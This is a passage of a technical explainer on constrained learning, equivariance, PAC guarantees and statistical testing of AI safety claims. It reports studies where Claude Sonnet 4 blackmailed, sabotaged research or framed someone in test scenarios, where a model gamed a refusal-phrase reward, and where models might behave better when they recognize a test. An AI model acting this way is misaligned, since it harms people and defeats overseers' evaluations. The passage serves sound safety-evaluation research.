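Robustness requires a model's answer to stay correct when the input changes, while invariance requires only that it stay the same. The constraint from Boero and colleagues, $\|f_\theta(g(x)) - f_\theta(x)\|^2 \le c$ for almost every $x$, limits how much a change $g$ to the input can change the prediction. A developer can enforce it on unlabeled data because it doesn't involve the correct answers. But a model that gives every input the same output also satisfies it, so training also needs an accuracy objective.

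In image classification, $g$ might rotate a photograph by 10 degrees. The developer has to decide which rotations should leave the answer unchanged, since turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Small permitted differences can also add up. If each 10-degree turn is allowed to change a predicted probability by up to 0.05, nine turns could change it by up to 0.45.

For a credit decision, $g$ might change the applicant's recorded gender. Suppose the output is the predicted probability of repayment, $c$ is 0.01 and the lender approves anyone above 50%. The prediction may then differ by up to 0.1 between the two versions, so the lender could approve an applicant recorded as a man at 54% but reject the same applicant recorded as a woman at 46%. To prevent this, the developer needs a much smaller $c$ or a separate constraint near the cut-off.

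Even $c = 0$ doesn't guarantee equal treatment in a broader sense. A model that isn't given the gender field makes the same prediction when that field changes, but it can still use other fields that tend to differ between men and women. Rivas and Frank's classifiers did not use the sex field, so they met this constraint exactly, but they still had a gap of 19 points.

### Building symmetry into the network

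Sometimes the output should change with the input. If someone rotates a system of moving particles, a model's prediction of their future positions should rotate too. This property is called equivariance, and invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. Engineers can design a network that is equivariant for every input, but such networks can be hard to train, and they fit poorly when the data are not perfectly symmetric.

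Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, start with a flexible network and tighten it during training. Each layer $i$ is the sum of an equivariant part and an unrestricted part:

$$f^i = f^{i}_{\text{eq}} + \gamma_i\, f^{i}_{\text{free}}$$

The constraint is $\gamma_i = 0$ for every layer, and each layer has its own multiplier. All the $\gamma_i$ start at 1. The longer a $\gamma_i$ stays positive, the harder its multiplier pushes it towards zero.

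A few constraints on the layers thus take the place of one for every input and rotation. The paper proves that if no $\gamma_i$ is larger than $\bar\gamma$ in size, the deviation from equivariance on any input $x$, under any of the transformations, is at most

$$2\bar\gamma\,(M + C\bar\gamma)^{L-1}\, L\,B^2\,\|x\|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ limits how much a layer can magnify differences between its inputs, and $B$ and $C$ are further constants. For a network with four layers, $\bar\gamma = 0.01$ and all three constants equal to 1, the bound is about 8% of the input's size. If $M$ is 2, it rises to 65%. The guarantee is strong when the coefficients are zero or the layers magnify little, but it quickly becomes loose otherwise.

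In the experiments, this gradual approach often worked better than imposing strict symmetry from the start:

- On simulated particles, a network trained on 5,000 examples did slightly better than a standard equivariant network trained on 9,000, a saving of about 44%.
- When classifying three-dimensional shapes, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, and the average over classes rose from 77.1% to 79.9%. The second gain is uncertain because results varied by more than two points between runs.
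- When predicting the motion of a running person, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 35.3 with or without the new training method. Allowing slack where strict symmetry was costly reduced it to 23.8.

The running result makes sense because gravity makes up and down different for a runner. In this case, the first layers used the most slack, while the last ones stayed almost equivariant. Manolache and colleagues also measured the deviation from equivariance directly with five random rotations, and it fell close to zero by the end of training.

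### Safety decisions that should not depend on wording

A language model may refuse a harmful request that is stated plainly but comply when someone presents the same request differently. The per-prompt limits on harm described earlier treat the two versions as separate prompts. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead group the versions of each request and also measure how often a model handles all of them correctly. This measure takes the worst case over versions and the average over requests, as adversarial training does for photographs.

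OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, handled 85% of individual safety prompts correctly, but it handled every version correctly for only 26% of requests. A gap this large could arise even if no particular wording were a weak point. A model with an independent 85% chance of handling each version correctly would get all of eight versions right only 27% of the time. The stricter score also depends on how many versions the test includes, so scores from different tests aren't comparable.

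An obvious way to train for consistency is to penalize differences in loss between versions of a request. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on a multiple-choice version and 0.5 on an open-ended one. The penalty shrinks equally whether the second loss falls to 0.4 or the first rises to 0.2. Raising the lower loss, or levelling down, is a risk here because the training signals differ in quality. Software can check multiple-choice answers exactly, while another model has to judge open-ended answers and can be wrong.

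Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), therefore treats the checkable versions as a fixed reference. If $R_v$ is the loss on open-ended version $v$ and $\tau$ is the loss on the checkable versions, it adds the penalty

$$\sum_v (R_v - \tau)^2$$

and ignores the effect of the parameters on $\tau$ when calculating the training step. The penalty thus gives the model no direct reason to get worse on the checkable versions. It works in both directions, so it also holds back an open-ended version that scores suspiciously well, on the assumption that the model has found a way to please the judge.

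The table shows the percentage of correct results for Qwen-2.5-14B after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The test prompts came from different generating models and procedures than the training prompts.

| Model or training | Safety: single prompts | Safety: all versions | Moral dilemmas: single prompts | Moral dilemmas: all versions |
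|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1 | 26.5 | 77.4 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 73.0 | 13.7 | 62.7 | 14.7 |
| GRPO with the symmetric penalty | 62.3 | 8.8 | 53.1 | 3.7 |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2 | 60.8 | 80.7 | 47.8 |

The symmetric penalty made all of these results worse, as expected from the levelling-down argument. AIR more than quadrupled the share of safety requests that the model handled correctly in every version. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less informative, because that model was not trained on these prompt formats, and some of its failures may be failures of format rather than safety.

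Wang and colleagues also tested replacing the judge with a crude rule that rewarded typical refusal phrases. With GRPO alone, the model earned nearly perfect rewards but had not become safe, according to a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also learned to satisfy the rule, but it scored much better with the stricter judge because the multiple-choice versions still provided a reliable signal.

AIR is a penalty with one fixed weight for all requests, so it doesn't limit the difference on any single request. Even with AIR, the model failed on at least one version of 39% of the safety requests. A pointwise form of AIR would give each request its own multiplier, but this would also give more weight to the judge's mistakes.

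## Testing whether a requirement holds on new inputs

The methods described so far, including multipliers and searches for the worst variation, work on a finite set of training examples. Once in use, a model also receives inputs outside that set. Theoretical results describe what a finite sample can guarantee about those inputs. Developers can also test the model on new inputs, but small test sets can't reveal low failure rates.

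### What the theory promises

In classical learning theory, a training method is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, given enough examples, it very probably returns a model whose expected loss is close to the lowest possible. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended this definition to problems with constraints. Boero and colleagues use a version for pointwise constraints. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the model must satisfy

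$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_0(f_\theta,z)] - P^*\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[\ell(f_\theta,z)\le c\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $P^*$ is the lowest average objective that any available model can reach while meeting the requirement almost everywhere.

The second condition is a chance constraint, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, up to one in 1,000 new inputs may break the requirement by any amount. There is also a chance $\delta$ that the training sample was so unrepresentative that more than one in 1,000 will break it.

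A simple count shows why a model that satisfies every training constraint should satisfy most new ones. Suppose a developer chooses among $M$ models, and one of them breaks the requirement on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that $N$ random training examples include none of those inputs is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any model this bad passes is therefore at most $M e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

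$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}$$

With a million models, 50,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the violation rate is at most about 0.03%. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The formula then gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 440, which is useless as a bound because a share can't exceed 1. Theorists have better measures of flexibility than the number of possible models, but for networks that can memorize their training data, the resulting guarantees are usually still too weak to use.

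The first condition also rules out an average objective far below $P^*$. Training enforces only the constraints on sampled inputs, so a model can get below $P^*$ by breaking the requirement wherever the sample has no examples.

### Regions that matter a lot but rarely appear

For convex problems, Boero and colleagues prove that the trained model's average objective differs from $P^*$ by at most

$$3\,\zeta_0 + \gamma\,\zeta$$

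with high probability. Here $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the usual sampling errors for the objective and the constraint loss, meaning the largest difference between the sample average and the true average for any available model. The number $\gamma$ is the largest optimal multiplier.

The multiplier appears because leaving a region out of the sample has the same effect as dropping its constraints. The inputs a sample is most likely to miss can also have the largest multipliers. In the two-group example, the multiplier rose from about 40 to 413 when the rare group shrank from 1% to 0.1% of the data. Sampling errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a multiplier ten times as large can require 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee. Capping the multipliers improves the bound, but only because it relaxes the requirement.

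The earlier problem of choosing a number $\theta$ shows how slow learning can be without a limit on the multipliers. The objective to minimize is $(\theta-1)^2$, and $\theta$ may not exceed $x$ for almost every $x$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $\theta = 0$, where the objective is 1. A developer who has only samples will choose the smallest $x$ in the sample, because it is the largest $\theta$ that meets the requirement on every sampled point.

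If $x$ is uniform, the smallest of $N$ samples is typically about $1/N$, so the error shrinks quickly. But if small values are so rare that the chance of drawing one below $x$ is close to $e^{-1/x}$ when $x$ is small, the smallest sample is about $1/\ln N$.

| Number of samples | Uniform $x$: chosen $\theta$ | Uniform $x$: objective | Rare small $x$: chosen $\theta$ | Rare small $x$: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
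| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

In the second case, halving $\theta$ means squaring the number of samples, so getting from 0.07 to about 0.036 would take a trillion samples. For other distributions, $\theta$ shrinks even more slowly, and no single sample size works for all of them. The usual sampling errors don't reflect this, because the objective doesn't depend on $x$ and the average of $\theta - x$ converges at the normal rate.

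In both cases, however, the requirement is very likely to hold on a new input. After 1,000 samples, the next draw is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001, so the chance that it falls below the chosen $\theta$ is about one in 1,000 under either distribution. But the developer can't learn from the data how much worse the objective would be if the requirement held everywhere.

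Chamon and colleagues describe another way average constraints can go wrong. In their example, there are two models to choose from, and the better one only just meets both average constraints. In any finite sample, a random average comes out slightly above or below zero, so the better model appears to break one constraint or the other. No matter how many examples there are, training on the sample then picks the other model, which has twice the loss. Allowing a small tolerance on the constraints would avoid this.

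### Extra conditions for neural networks

For neural networks, Boero and colleagues rely on the earlier argument that a flexible network can approximate an average of other networks' outputs. They also assume that the losses are convex in the model's output and change only gradually with it, and that optimal multipliers exist even for slightly stricter limits. The error bound then includes an extra term for the duality gap, which more data can't reduce. A more flexible network reduces this term but usually increases the sampling errors.

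The theorem describes the best model that satisfies every training constraint, but no practical method is certain to find that model for a large network. Training with multipliers has a weaker guarantee, that at least one of the models that minimize the weighted loss comes close to meeting both conditions. Training may return a different one, as it could in the earlier example where $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ tied and only $\theta = 0$ met the limit. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) proved results for average constraints that cover every model that minimizes the weighted loss. Boero and colleagues leave the pointwise version for later work.

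So the theory is mainly useful for explaining what makes a requirement hard to learn. It doesn't certify any particular network, which leaves testing.

### When only the training results improved

Hounie and colleagues measured the shorter tails in re-ranking, tool calling and refusals on test data, so the benefits of pointwise constraints can carry over to new inputs, but in other experiments they didn't. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, pointwise constraints clearly changed the losses on training prompts but barely changed those on test prompts.

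The researchers switched datasets after this failure, so the good results of the refusal experiment don't show how often the method would work on a new dataset. Each multiplier acts only on its own training example. The model can lower the training loss either by learning something general about harmful requests or by memorizing that this prompt should be refused.

Hounie and colleagues also report a case in which the loss improved on test data but accuracy did not. They trained a Llama 2 model on pairs of answers, constraining the log-ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. Compared with SimPO, a standard preference-training method, pointwise constraints gave 5% more training pairs in which the preferred answer was more likely. On test pairs, the distribution of log-ratios also changed, but both methods got the same number of pairs right. A log-ratio can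 rise from −6 to −1, or from 2 to 4, without changing which answer is more likely. The log-ratio is only a surrogate, or stand-in, for ranking the answers correctly, so constraining it does not guarantee more correct rankings.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether good behavior on one kind of input carries over to others. This question is closely related to pointwise constraints, though they did not use them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so. The researchers gave the model different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved.

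| Extra training data | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training data was much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

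Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases that resemble the test risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer could run into the same problem by enforcing a limit on every prompt in a safety dataset and then testing on held-out prompts from the same dataset. A good result would show that the model stays within the limit on prompts like those in the dataset, but users may send other kinds.

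### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model breaks a requirement on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. A clean result therefore bounds the failure rate at roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), engineers typically use such tests to demonstrate the reliability of mechanical and electrical systems. The first two columns below come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

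| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100 million |
| 299 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 million |

About 3,000 tests with no failures support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If one of $n$ tests fails, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests. A developer who fixes that failure and reruns the same tests still can't claim 0.1%, because the model has now been adapted to them. Trying many versions causes a similar problem. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 tests by luck.

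The bound on the overall failure rate can also be low even if one group fails often. If a group makes up 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of its members, and 30 tests without a failure support a bound of only about 10% for that group. Supporting a bound of 0.1% separately for each of 20 groups would take 3,000 tests per group, or 60,000 in total.

Public safety benchmarks can be too small to measure rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A perfect score supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate at 95% confidence, so the benchmark is quite informative about harms that occur 1% of the time but nearly useless for much rarer ones. Comparing two models takes more data, and a developer needs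 about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The arithmetic assumes independent tests, but test authors often write many prompts from one template. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates, so that $m = 25$, and $\rho$ is 0.1, they count for about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this formula as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final figure. For the same reason, a hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each reply count as one trial.

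It also matters whether a test counts inputs or outputs. Anthropic's published results for Claude 2 listed four bad cases among 328 prompts, but the model had written five responses to each prompt. These figures give the share of prompts with a bad case, but they aren't enough to work out how often a single response was bad, which a user would want to know.

When direct testing can't show that the failure rate is low enough, the failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose a model and a separate filter each fail on 0.1% of harmful requests. Both fail on one request in a million if their failures are independent, but on 0.1% if they fail on the same requests. *R-BED* therefore uses the lower of the two failure rates as the upper bound on the combined rate unless there is evidence of independence.

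### Estimating failures too rare to see

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million by direct testing would take three million tests without a failure. Some newer methods need far fewer tests because they use more information from each prompt than whether one response passed.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal signals to make it less safe, sample responses from the altered model, then correct for how much likelier the change made each response. Suppose a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, and the altered model raises this to 10%. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model would be harmful. If the alteration made each of these 1,000 times likelier, the estimate is $50/500 \times 1/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000. With 500 responses from the original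 model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

That gives the risk for one prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how the risk grows with the number of prompts. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

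If the scores have a common type of tail, the highest score among $n$ prompts rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The effect is that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Here is an invented example with a factor of 1.5:

| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's elicitation probability | Source |
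|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% ($10^{-6}$) | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% ($10^{-4}$) | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% ($10^{-2.67}$) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% ($10^{-1.78}$) | Forecast |

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must typically have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores.

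Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which software can compute directly. In a smaller experiment with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also varied the model's background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no tested instruction had yet made the bad option the more likely one, which is when a developer would need the forecast.

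A behavior can become likely at scale even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing it, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%.

The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the test. If one unusual phrase switches a model into harmful behavior, the ten highest scores from ordinary prompts may not reveal it. The experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test, while large services handle billions of prompts a day. The estimates also depend on which prompts people send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimated how often 12 language models would use extreme amounts of resources, found that the probabilities varied substantially between models and between collections of prompts.

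### What a clean test leaves open

All these calculations assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 100,000 of the inputs the tests are drawn from. A set of 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of containing none. If the service then opens in a new country where 5% of inputs are of this kind, the model will fail on 5% of inputs there, despite the bound of 0.1%. Kaur compared two harmful-request benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

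Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 independent random prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that violates the requirement, and can then reuse or share it. A skilled attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and should need far fewer attempts.

Testers can imitate attackers, but a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have succeeded on an unsafe model. Kaur therefore suggests trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. Suppose it works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable by nine. Around 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses would provide the same evidence if unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones had a rate of 0.05%. If the attack works on 90%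 of both kinds of model, its failure doesn't help distinguish them. The result would also look more reassuring than it should if the model recognized the test and behaved better during it.

A test counts only the violations that its measure detects. If a grader catches half of all violations at random, 3,000 tests with no detected violations support an upper bound of 0.2% on the violation rate, instead of 0.1%. If the grader misses one type of violation completely, such as an apology followed by harmful instructions, running more tests will not reveal it.

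### A checklist for claims about every input

1. What does the limit apply to? It might be the loss on each input, the average for a group, or a surrogate such as the probability of a standard refusal. Ask for examples that only just pass, and judge whether they are acceptable.
2. Which inputs does "every" cover? A developer can check every training example and every test example, but not every input that users might send.
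3. Did training relax any constraints? If so, ask which inputs received slack and whether they belong to the same group.
4. Where did the test inputs come from? They should differ from the training data at least as much as real use will, and the developer should not have adjusted the model after seeing the results.
5. How many independent tests were there, and how many violations? *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures. For example, 14 violations in 3,000 tests are 0.47%, which rounds to 0%.
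6. What is the upper bound on the violation rate, both overall and for the smallest group that matters?
7. How bad were the violations? The largest loss and the CVaR show this, while a pass rate doesn't.
8. How often does the grader miss a violation? Someone should have checked a sample of the passes by hand.
9. Has anyone searched for violations on purpose, and does the same search succeed on a model known to be unsafe?
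10. What did the model give up to meet the limit, such as helpfulness or accuracy on ordinary inputs?
11. When will the developer test again? A new group of users, a new tool or another round of training can make the old results out of date.
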